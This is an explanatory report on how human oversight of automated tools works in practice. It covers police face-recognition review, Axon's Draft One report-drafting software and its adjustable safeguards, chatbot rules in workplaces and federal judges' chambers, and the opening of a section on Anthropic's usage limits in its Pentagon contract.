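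In the other task the random details were biographical. One candidate was said to have committed similar crimes, another to have been in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third to have served in the military. Of the participants who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with the similar record. The man said to have been in prison could not have committed the robbery, yet 26.2% chose him, more than chose the former serviceman. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "incarcerated" and missed the date.

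The experiment qualifies the earlier finding about displayed results, since a score changed how similar the faces looked but not whom people accused. The faces in the first task were all of White men and those in the second all of Black men. Race may therefore explain some of the difference, so the experiment does not prove that criminal records are more dangerous than scores. But police reviewers may well see a candidate's criminal record. In New York, for example, the detective runs a background check before the supervisor makes a final decision.

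### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that rules requiring human oversight fail to help and also do harm. He examined 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten manuals, policies and rulings on American tools that score the risk that defendants pose or that children face. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that a person must keep discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

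His first premise is that people cannot reliably do what these documents expect of them. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone rubber-stamp the output. When people have real discretion, they tend to follow an algorithm's bad advice and overrule its good advice. American judges, for instance, often detain defendants whom a risk tool recommends for release. None of the documents defines "meaningful" involvement, and the usual ways of achieving it have not worked well. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

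He argues that the way agencies use algorithms makes this likely. They adopt one because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the original judgment.

The second premise is that a promise of oversight makes people more willing to accept a flawed system. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had serious doubts about a tool that predicts reoffending, but let judges use it in sentencing on the understanding that they would exercise discretion. The promise also shifts blame to the people who use the system. After Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the software blamed the police officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible, because they had chosen to put the system into use.

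He concludes that everyone should assume human oversight does not work until an agency proves otherwise. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm is suitable at all and give evidence that people can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would do the job, and the agency would keep monitoring the staff afterwards. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan.

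In 2022, the study that New York's police had cited in support of human review turned out not to cover human accuracy.

### Replies to Green

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the evidence mixed. They cite studies in which operators caught a machine's errors, and research on what helps them do so. Green himself cites a case in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their risk tool's mistakes.

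Sterz and colleagues propose that human oversight works only if the overseer has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, is in control of their own actions, and wants to reduce the risk. The officer who led Woodruff's case knew at the arrest that she had the wrong woman, but believed she had no power to act on it. The three people who had approved the match could have rejected it, but the poor image kept them from seeing that they should.

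Another reply is that overall accuracy is the wrong measure of a police review. A reviewer who rejects some correct matches may be less accurate than the software alone and still be useful, because wrong matches do much more harm than missed ones. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers who read "same person" still rejected 75% of the pairs that showed different people. A department that abolished its review would lose that protection. This does not refute Green, who does not want to abolish human checks either. He objects to treating them as enough to justify using the system.

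His claim about legitimacy is harder to test, since nobody knows what officials would have done without a human check to point to. But the British case supports him, because the Home Office defended a biased algorithm by pointing to trained staff before inspectors had checked what investigators knew.

He wants a ban on police facial recognition even if it works well, because of the surveillance it makes possible, so better reviewers would not resolve all of his objections. But someone who rejects the ban can still accept the burden of proof, which depends only on the evidence that human checks often fail.

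### What makes a review better

Choosing reviewers by ability is the best-supported improvement. The examiners in the Australian test beat their colleagues by about 20 percentage points, although White and colleagues could not tell whether this came from talent, training or working alongside other specialists. They recommend testing candidates on the task itself, because skill varies widely and experience does not predict it. Some comparison methods recommended in training guidelines have failed to improve accuracy. A rule like Virginia's, which requires a trained examiner, therefore does not guarantee a skilled one. One test may not be enough to identify skilled examiners. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reports that people with high scores on a standard face test do not always have superior ability.

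A second reviewer helps most when their judgment is independent of the first's. Suppose each of two reviewers accepts 25% of wrong matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only about 6%. If the same resemblance misleads them both, the second reviewer may catch almost none of the errors the first missed. In an experiment that Howard and colleagues describe, people matched faces better in pairs than alone, but not as well as they would have if their errors had been independent.

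Stewart and Kukucka recommend that the second reviewer not know what the first decided, so that the second opinion is independent. The same principle applies to the software's answer. Hua and colleagues note that statistically combining separate human and algorithm judgments can outperform either alone, whereas people who see the algorithm's answer before deciding usually do worse than the algorithm.

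Stewart and Kukucka also propose hiding the similarity scores, shuffling the candidate list and withholding details such as a criminal record. They did not test these measures, but an experiment with fingerprint examiners supports shuffling. Researchers secretly changed the order of the computer's results, and the examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match. A department that wants reviewers to see the scores eventually can have them record a decision first and document any later change. This would not stop people from switching to a wrong answer, as Hua's participants did, but it would leave a record that a supervisor or defence lawyer could question.

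None of these measures gives the reviewer information beyond the two faces, so a close enough lookalike can still get through. Departments could find out how often this happens. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people who could not have committed the crime to candidate lists, such as someone who died before it happened. A reviewer who picks one has certainly made a mistake. White and colleagues suggest planting known matches as well, which would show how often reviewers miss the right person. Together, the two methods would give a police department the kind of evidence Green asks for, though they would take up some of the examiners' time.

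## Police reports drafted by a language model

Axon, a major supplier of police body cameras, announced Draft One in spring 2024. The software drafts a police report from a camera's audio, and the officer is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. Each department decides how much checking to require and can turn most of Axon's safeguards on or off. Until December 2025 the software did not save its first draft, so departments could not measure afterward how much their officers had changed.

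KGTV's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (September 2026) described a "small but growing number" of Michigan departments using AI for reports.

### From recording to signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains how an officer produces a draft report. When she stops recording, the audio uploads automatically and speech recognition transcribes it. Five minutes later she can ask for a draft. She selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether she made an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The program suggests details that the transcript may lack, which she can type or dictate. A language model then combines the transcript and her additions into a narrative.

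The model is a variant of ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. It processes the audio but not the video, so it cannot describe a gesture or an injury unless somebody mentions it. It can also mistake where words came from. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts that in Heber City, Utah, the software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because the camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* in the background. Other mistakes would be harder to spot. EFF asks whether a report could present a suspect's "yeah", said to show that he is listening, as agreement or a confession.

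The officer must check the draft, add what she saw and fill in the bracketed blanks the model leaves where it lacks information. She then types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail, believes it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection" and will testify to its accuracy if needed.

### Which controls a department can change

The guide describes these controls:

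| Control | What it does | What the department can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketed blanks | Stops an officer submitting a report with a blank still in it | The guide describes no way to switch this off |
| Signed statement | Makes the officer confirm that she reviewed the report | May change the wording |
| Incident limits | Block drafts by type of incident, level of charge or arrest | Felonies and arrests blocked by default, but the department may allow them |
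| Planted errors | Insert absurd sentences that the officer must remove | Optional |
| Minimum editing | Requires changes to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words | Optional, and may only warn the officer |
| Disclosure text | Adds a header or footer about the use of AI | Optional, and officers can delete it |
| Draft retention | Saves the model's original draft | Off by default |

Planted errors test whether an officer has at least skimmed the text. One of Axon's examples is a spy network that turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". An officer could remove an error this obvious and still overlook a wrong street name.

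A minimum-editing requirement is also a weak test of whether an officer has checked the draft. In a 400-word draft, the 10% threshold is 40 words. Deleting words, moving them and filling in blanks all count, so an officer can reach the threshold without checking any facts. The officer also has to make these edits when the draft is already accurate.

The limits on incident type depend on what the officer enters. If the program won't draft a felony report, she can go back, reclassify the incident and get her draft. Axon anticipated this, and the audit trail records the incident type and charge for each request, so a supervisor who checks it will see the change. An officer using Axon's evidence system can also copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, before she has to sign.

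### How a default becomes local policy

If a department buys Draft One and writes no rules for it, the software's settings become its policy in practice. Under the defaults Axon chose, officers cannot use the software to draft felony reports, and it does not keep the original drafts.

A rule built into the software, such as a block on drafting felony reports, has an advantage over a written one because it works even if an officer forgets it. But an administrator can remove the block by changing a setting. Although the audit trail records the change, residents reading the written policy would not learn of it unless the department updated the text.

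Boulder, Colorado, relies heavily on the vendor, Axon, even to explain the tool to residents. The city's public page describes the officer's sign-off and refers readers to Axon's website for the most detailed information.

Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) discusses an investigation by Tekendra Parmar for Mother Jones, which found from government documents that police were disabling oversight tools. Many departments trying Draft One were not disclosing that they used AI. This may not have broken any rule, since an officer who omits the disclosure still complies if the department's policy makes it optional.

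Officers' working habits can also make a setting ineffective. A police spokesman told Westword, a Denver newspaper, that officers in Aurora, Colorado, typically paste the draft into a Word document and edit it there. Draft One only measures edits made before the officer copies the text, so a minimum-editing rule would not count those changes.

### The 2025 records investigation

In spring 2025 EFF sent public records requests to dozens of agencies that it believed were using Draft One. It asked for reports, audit logs, settings, policies and emails with Axon, and published its findings that July. Not every agency had written a policy. EFF found that whether a department could even list its AI-drafted reports depended largely on whether it required a disclosure:

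| Department | Disclosure in the report | Could it find its AI-drafted reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Palm Beach County, Florida | Required | Yes, more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025 |
| Lake Havasu City, Arizona | Required | Yes |
| Lafayette, Indiana | Not required | No |
| Frederick, Colorado | Automatic at first, then switched off | Only while the disclosure was on, until Axon helped |

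Palm Beach County also limited Draft One to incidents without a criminal charge, a stricter rule than Axon's default. Campbell, California, required a disclosure too, but outsiders could not count the disclosures because state law exempts police reports from public release.

The Palm Beach figure is a count of reports that contain the disclosure. Staff found them by searching for the words "Draft One", so they would have missed any report from which an officer had deleted the footer. The figure therefore cannot show how often officers obeyed the disclosure rule.

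The audit logs recorded when an officer requested a draft, when she signed the statement and when someone changed the settings, but they did not record the text. An auditor needs both the draft and the final report to measure how much the officer edited. In the final report alone, a sentence she wrote looks the same as one she accepted without reading. The auditor could not rely on a new draft generated from the same recording, because the model might word it differently.

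An auditor could still have used the logs to identify some reports that officers had not reviewed properly. Reading 400 words takes well over a minute, so an officer who signed a draft of that length 20 seconds after it appeared had not reviewed it properly. A longer gap would prove little, because the officer might have been doing something else. The auditor could also find errors by comparing the final report with the recording, but could not tell whether the model or the officer had introduced them. An officer facing discipline for a false statement could therefore blame the software.

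Even the controls that a department switched on could fail. Axon told police in Frederick that a bug had at least three times let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting an unread draft.

### Axon's reply and the changes to the product

Axon had chosen not to save drafts. At a panel discussion quoted by EFF, the software's product manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague compared a draft to the earlier versions of a report written in a word processor, which police do not have to keep. EFF objected that a report from Draft One has two sources, the software and the officer. The objection is sound, because an officer who revises her own draft is changing her own account, while a model's draft may contain things she never saw or heard.

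Axon said in a written response that Draft One has safeguards to make its use "visible at every stage". The logs do show that officers used the tool, but at the time they could not show what an officer had done with the draft.

Axon tracked internally which reports had used Draft One, and exported a list for Frederick when the department could not make one. Axon's *Detailed Explanation of Use Case* (2025), dated two weeks before EFF published, describes comparing drafts with the reports officers submitted, after a language model has removed personal details, to improve the product. Axon therefore had a way to study officers' editing that their own departments lacked.

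Axon has since changed Draft One in two ways that help auditors. Administrators can now produce a department-wide report of its use, a feature EFF could not find in the 2025 manuals. Citing new legislation, Axon also scheduled a December 2025 release for an option to keep original drafts. Axon says the option is off by default to avoid storing drafts before a department has updated its policies.

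When draft retention is on, an auditor can compare the original draft with the signed report. But the software does not store what the officer typed or dictated before the model wrote the draft. If she supplied five details and the model included them all correctly, the comparison will show little editing even though she did a good deal of the work. A small difference between the draft and the report therefore doesn't prove that an officer signed without checking it.

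### Time saved and quality

Axon's marketing included a claim from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82%. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, told Proof News that the figure came from officers' own estimates (*Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*).

*No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim in a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, only some of whom had access to the software. The researchers compared the times at which officers started and filed their reports, and found no saving. A trial of that size could miss a small effect, but would be very unlikely to miss one of 82%. About half of the officers who used Draft One believed it had saved them time, Adams said in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). A department that evaluates the tool by asking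 its staff may therefore get the wrong answer.

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also found no significant time saving in a three-month trial and did not keep the software, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department*. The deputy chief said that reviewing the drafts took up the time saved by generating them. Language models have improved considerably since these trials, so a current draft may need fewer corrections. But an officer still has to check it against her memory and the recording, and a department that buys the software to save time gives her a reason to check less carefully.

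Adams and his co-authors then tested quality by giving 80 reports from the trial to 92 police supervisors, who had an average of almost 22 years' experience in approving reports and did not know which ones had involved AI. According to the ACLU, 20 of them had. The supervisors rated the two kinds about equally overall, but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. The estimated drop in accuracy ratings would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

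The accuracy finding is suggestive but not strong. Its p-value was 0.038, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two kinds of report were equally good. The researchers examined several qualities, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a difference by chance. All six estimates favoured the officers' own reports, but they are not independent, because they came from the same supervisors reading the same reports. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to a reader, which may differ from how well it matched events.

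Supervisors did no better than chance at identifying which reports had involved AI. They rated those reports as less complete, as one would expect from software that works only from speech, but approved about 22% of reports both with and without AI. A department that relies on supervisors to catch a careless officer's mistakes has the same problem as one that relies on a second face examiner.

A different product also had discouraging results in England. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* describes a tool that Hertfordshire police used to turn interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The statements were harder to read than those officers wrote, and some contained false details that the model had invented. The tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to figures from Adams that the ACLU published.

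### Prosecutors who refuse AI-assisted reports

Prosecutors care who wrote a report because its author may have to defend it in court. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, told Fortune (2024) that prosecutors never want an officer to testify that the AI wrote it. The signed statement is meant to prevent that, but it cannot help an officer who has forgotten the event. Adams and Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, argued in the RTI International interview that officers remember an event better if they write the account themselves. Adams suggested that an officer start with her own notes or outline, let the model draft the report from them, and then edit every sentence.

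The prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, said in a memo quoted by EFF that it would not accept any police narrative produced with AI assistance, though it hoped such reports would become reliable. In Santa Clara County, California, the district attorney's office instead suggested that police disclose their use of Draft One in each report. Police in Campbell, a city in that county, began using the software before Axon had finished the feature that would add the disclosure.

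King County prosecutors' refusal to accept AI-assisted reports is hard to enforce by reading the reports, since experienced supervisors could not recognise the AI-assisted ones. Prosecutors would have to trust officers to disclose their use of AI or ask the department for its audit logs. Those logs would record the use of Draft One, but not whether an officer had pasted her notes into an ordinary chatbot.

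### Utah's and California's laws

Utah's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025, requires every police agency to have a policy on generative AI that lists the permitted tools and tasks. Any report written wholly or partly with such a tool must carry a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. The law does not require agencies to keep the AI-generated draft.

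California's governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, requires each agency to adopt a policy under which an AI-assisted report must name the program used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that she reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage the AI used. The draft does not count as the officer's own statement, so she has some protection if a defence lawyer finds an error in it that she corrected.

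Utah's law covers any generative AI, while California's begins with a broad definition but then refers specifically to systems that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report. An agency could argue that California's law doesn't cover reports that a chatbot drafts from typed notes.

Neither law controls how a department sets most of the vendor's safeguards. A California agency may allow drafts for felonies, skip the planted errors and require no minimum amount of editing. The Utah Legislature's bill *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have made each agency publish which safeguards it required, which it did not use and which its staff could bypass. The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to none, but the House defeated it on 6 March by striking its enacting clause, according to the legislative record on FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial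 Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

### Checking compliance in 2026

California agencies had until 1 January 2026 to adopt their policies, according to *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a client note from the law firm LCW. Police in Fresno, who use Draft One, were preparing for the law when KVPR (2025) covered its signing. Draft One's setting for retaining drafts was still off by default in Axon's May 2026 guide. Even with a policy in place, a California department that left the setting off would break the law with every Draft One report, unless it saved the drafts some other way.

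Two other features could cause a breach even with retention on. One option deletes each draft along with the recordings it was based on, which is too early if the department keeps reports longer than footage. Axon warns such departments not to use this option. The software also deletes the original draft when a department redacts a narrative to seal part of an incident in Axon's records system, so staff have to download a copy first if the law requires them to keep the original.

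An auditor can now calculate how often officers comply with the disclosure rule. The departmental usage report lists who has used Draft One, and the audit trail records which officers signed the statement. The auditor would sample the signed reports and count how many contain the required wording. The rate should not be based on all requests for drafts, because officers sometimes discard a draft and write the report themselves. A sample of signed reports leaves out officers who copied less than half the text, so a careful auditor would also check requests with no signature.

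The retained drafts allow a more useful test of whether officers catch errors. An auditor could compare a sample of drafts with the recordings, list the factual mistakes and count how many the officers left in. If the drafts contained 50 mistakes and 40 remained in the signed reports, the officers had corrected only 20% of them, however many words they had changed. SB 524 requires agencies to keep the drafts, but it does not require anyone to make this comparison and sets no penalty for an agency that fails to keep them.

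## Chatbot rules in workplaces and judges' chambers

A police department that buys Draft One can list the officers who use it, but an employer has no such record of staff who use free chatbots on their own phones. Most evidence of compliance in offices therefore comes from asking employees or from mistakes that outsiders noticed in the finished work.

### What employees admit

The largest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work at the University of Melbourne, and the professional services firm KPMG helped fund the study. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 adults in 47 countries completed it online, about 1,000 in each country. The 32,352 who had jobs also answered questions about AI at work.

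One survey question asked how often people had used "AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" at work. Among employees who use AI, 56% answered never, 13% rarely, and 31% sometimes or more often, so 44% admitted doing so at least once. The share in Australia was also 44%, according to the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust in AI global insights 2025 Australia snapshot* (2025).

The share of people who admitted a breach, like the Washington Post's share of departments, is weak evidence of what share of AI uses break a rule. But most of those people said it happened at least sometimes, so most were not reporting a single slip.

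The survey also asked whether the employer had a policy or guidance on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. Of the employees, 34% reported a policy guiding its use, 6% reported a ban, 41% said there was neither and 19% did not know. These figures measure how many employees know of a policy, not how many employers have one. Some of those who admitted breaking a rule may have been thinking of an older one, such as a rule on confidential data.

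Self-reports like these can overstate or understate rule-breaking. Gillespie and colleagues warn that people tend to hide behaviour that looks bad, even in an anonymous survey, so the true share may be higher. Ignorance of the rules probably also lowers the reported share, since 56% said they had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and people can't report breaking a rule they don't know about. But the question did not define a breach, so some people may have counted trivial ones. The researchers had no records of use to compare with the answers.

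The fieldwork is also two years old. In the 17 countries the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, and it has probably risen further since.

### Do bans make things worse?

About half of the employees who use AI said they had put company information or copyrighted material into a public AI tool. The rate was highest where the employer had banned generative AI:

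| Employer's rule, as the employee reported it | Had uploaded such material to a public tool |
|---|---|
| Ban on generative AI | 67% |
| Policy guiding its use | 56% |
| Not sure | 38% |
| No policy | 33% |

Gillespie and colleagues conclude that outright bans "may be ineffective". The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because people who obey a ban stop using AI and so drop out of the percentage. In a hypothetical firm with 100 staff and no policy, 60 people use AI and a third of them, 20 people, upload company files. In a firm of the same size with a ban, only 20 people use AI and two-thirds of them, about 13 people, upload files. The ban has reduced the number of people uploading files, although the rate among users has doubled.

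Some employees do obey bans. Of the 27% who never use AI at work, 14% gave as a reason that their employer did not approve or allow it, which is about 4% of all employees. Employers may also impose bans because their staff handle sensitive material, or because someone has already leaked it. The survey does show that many people keep using AI under a ban, and that most of them have given company material to a public tool.

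### What judges know about their own chambers

A federal judge in the United States runs a small office, called chambers, with a few law clerks and sometimes student interns, and can set its rules on AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey that asked judges about these rules. The survey went to a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 replied.

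Of the 108 who answered the question about policy, a third permitted AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it and 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban. Another 24.1% had no official policy. Policies varied a good deal within these categories. One judge who chose "formally prohibited" lets clerks use AI for research in Westlaw, a legal database, while one who chose "permitted and encouraged" forbids using it to generate the content of orders or opinions.

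The survey had a 22% response rate, and judges who were interested in AI or disliked it may have been more likely to answer. Its measure of compliance is also limited because it asked judges what other people in their chambers do, and some wrote that they did not know. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss their staff's use of AI than to imagine it, so a judge who bans AI and reports that nobody uses it may be unaware that someone does.

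MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* describes some courts' unwritten policies as amounting to "don't ask, don't tell". Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, who co-wrote the survey, told MLex that federal courts were "all operating on an ad hoc basis".

### Judge Neals and the intern

Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, had banned generative AI from legal research and drafting in his chambers, but had told his staff only verbally. On 30 June 2025, his chambers issued an opinion in a securities case involving the drug company CorMedix. According to a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley, 2025), the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited, quoted words that were not in the past decisions it cited, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed.

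The defendants' lawyers pointed out the errors on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. He issued a new one in August and acknowledged in a footnote that he had issued a draft by mistake. The footnote, as he later quoted it, did not mention AI.

Neals (2025) explained what had happened in a letter that October to the director of the courts' administrative office. A law student intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and without telling anyone. This broke both the judge's rule and the law school's ban on generative AI in internships. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool, but this one went onto the docket, the court's official record of the case, before any review.

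Skipping the review did more damage than breaking the ban. Staff could have caught the false quotations by checking them against their sources, even without knowing that the intern had used ChatGPT.

Neals has since put his ban in writing and strengthened the review. A written rule is easier to prove and harder to misremember, though the law school's "strict policy" had not stopped the same student. The boundary of the new ban is also unclear. Neals distinguishes generative AI used for drafting from ordinary research tools with AI built in. He regards such tools as unavoidable, and his citation checker is one of them. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reported that his response dismayed supporters of AI, and that other judges and law professors saw more to gain from embracing the technology.

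### Judge Wingate and the draft order

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. According to a letter to the judge from Grassley (2025), the order named people and organisations that were not parties to the case, misquoted the law, and relied on statements from four people who appeared nowhere in the record. The Clarke County Tribune's *Senate Judiciary chairman wants answers* reported that both sides noticed the errors and the state's lawyers asked for a correction two days later.

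Wingate replaced the order the next day. On 1 August he called the mistakes "clerical" and wrote that "No further explanation is warranted." A month later, a magistrate judge in the same court ordered a lawyer suspected of filing AI-generated citations to explain them under oath.

After the senator wrote, Wingate (2025) explained to the administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information about the case. As in New Jersey, an early draft had gone onto the docket without the usual review. His letter mentions no rule in his chambers against using AI, so the clerk may not have broken one, but the chambers clearly departed from its practice of reviewing every draft.

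The judge now requires a second clerk to review each draft independently before he sees it, and staff must attach a printed copy of every case the draft cites. The printed cases would expose an invented precedent, but someone could have found the four nonexistent witnesses only by checking the order against the case file.

Both judges removed their faulty orders from public view, but anyone can still compare the versions because lawyers in each case had attached the original to a court filing. The Mississippi litigation continued under Wingate until 22 October 2026, when a federal appeals court vacated his later injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that Wingate's orders had also cited a nonexistent case.

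The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) circulated national guidance on 31 July 2025, after both orders had been issued. It recommends that staff independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use. The office describes the guidance as suggestions, pending a permanent policy. Grassley wants formal rules. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he rejected the judges' attempts to attribute the errors to their staff, saying a lawyer could not excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal.

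### Sullivan & Cromwell's training

The New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had stronger rules than either judge. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before using the firm's generative AI tools, and the firm tracked who had done so. According to a letter quoted in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026), the firm told lawyers in the training to "trust nothing and verify everything". Failing to verify AI output independently violated the firm's policy.

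Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reported that on 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case that contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the Bankruptcy Code. Some of the errors were hallucinations, false material that an AI system had made up. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. The list of corrections ran to three pages, according to ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*.

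Sullivan & Cromwell partner Andrew Dietderich wrote to the judge on 18 April and admitted that the firm's AI policies "were not followed" (Legal IT Insider, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*). *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) notes that a secondary review also failed. The firm then rechecked its other filings in the case and found no further errors that it attributed to AI.

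The training records could show that a lawyer had learned the rule, but it was much harder to track whether the lawyer obeyed it when an urgent motion was due. Los Angeles police had the same gap between what their forms recorded and what happened in their arrests.

Mukunda also reports that a database of similar incidents grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many of the entries involve small firms or people representing themselves, who may have had no policy to break. The increase must be partly due to wider use of AI and more people looking for its errors, so it does not show that lawyers have become more careless.

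### Why chatbot rules are harder to enforce

A police face search needs a gallery of identified faces and usually an account that the department or another agency controls, so the inspector in Los Angeles could start from a list of all 380 searches on the county system. Clearview was an exception because officers could get free trials by themselves. Nearly all chatbots are like Clearview in this respect, since anyone with a phone can open an account. The record of what they typed stays with the vendor and in that account, and the employer would normally need the employee's cooperation or a court order to see it.

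Gillespie and colleagues found that, among employees who use AI for work, 70% use free public tools and 42% use tools their employer provides. Respondents could choose both answers, and at least 12% must have done so.

Without the chat log, an employer has trouble finding out what staff disclosed to a chatbot. Neals could say that no confidential information had reached ChatGPT because his intern had no access to any. Wingate gave a similar assurance about his clerk but did not say how he knew.

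A sensible security rule can make AI use harder to trace. D.C. Courts' *Guide to Artificial Intelligence* tells staff never to enter court information into an unapproved tool and not to use a court email address to register for one. An employee who enters court information anyway but follows the email rule will have used a personal address, which the court cannot search.

Mistakes in court documents are unusually likely to be discovered, because the opposing lawyers receive the document, know how to check it and benefit from finding an error. An internal budget memo has no such reader, so an invented figure in it is less likely to be noticed. In either setting, accurate work doesn't reveal that someone used a chatbot against the rules. If every quotation that Neals's intern found had been genuine, the intern would still have broken the ban, but probably nobody would have known.

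### Testing the remedies

An approved tool can bring the log back under the employer's control and keep confidential material inside a system the employer has vetted. In the surveys, many people with an approved tool still seem to use public ones, but the figures don't measure whether they would have used public tools more without it. The choice of tool can also affect accuracy. Jaitley and colleagues explain that products from legal publishers can draw on real cases, which reduces the risk of invented ones, though they may still misdescribe what a case decided. A clerk for one judge in their survey, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo she had already written, and ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used.

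Blocking chatbot websites works only on the employer's devices and network. There appears to be no good measurement of how many people give up when blocked and how many switch to their phones. Upload rates under bans suggest the second group is not small.

Logging has a similar weakness when it depends on the user. EDRM's *Chambers Guidance*, a model policy for judges, asks staff to disclose when they have used a language model and to keep their prompts and its answers in the chambers' files. A reviewer could then see which passages need the closest check. But this relies on honesty, and 57% of the employees in the Melbourne survey admitted hiding their use of AI or presenting its work as their own. D.C. Courts' *AI Internal Use Policy* likewise relies on users to report when they have given a tool something they should not have.

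The evidence on training is discouraging, but only correlational. In the Melbourne survey, 63% of employees with some AI training or education reported careless or inappropriate use, compared with 46% of those without, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI. Trained employees were also more likely to examine AI output critically most of the time (53% to 40%). They may be more confident people who take more risks and also know more about the tools. The survey counted any training in AI, so it is weak evidence about courses on an employer's own rules, such as the mandatory course for Washington's local courts that D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First* describes. Most federal judges had not been offered training by their court administration or were not sure whether they had.

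Checking the finished work is more promising, because it does not depend on anyone admitting to AI use. Opposing lawyers found the errors this way in all three cases, and Wingate's second clerk could do the same before an order goes out. But both judges already had a review process, and in each case someone bypassed it. A filing system that blocked an order until a second clerk had signed it would make the review harder to skip, although a second reader can also miss errors, as happened at Sullivan & Cromwell.

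Courts could use the same method to get the compliance rate they lack. An auditor could draw 300 orders at random and check every quotation and citation. If none was fabricated, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 of all orders contained a fabrication. This audit would test the rule that staff must verify their work. It would not detect a clerk who broke a ban on chatbots but checked the results carefully, or one who pasted a sealed document into a personal chatbot account.

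## The Pentagon: the vendor's limits or the user's own rules

Anthropic let the American defence department use its language model, Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Like an employer whose staff use chatbots on their own phones, the company could not see what anyone typed. In February 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused, and the government excluded it from defence work. It was still excluded in December, after two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had acted legally.

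### What the contract banned

The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin drew on emails, draft contract terms and sworn statements. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but the two bans applied throughout.

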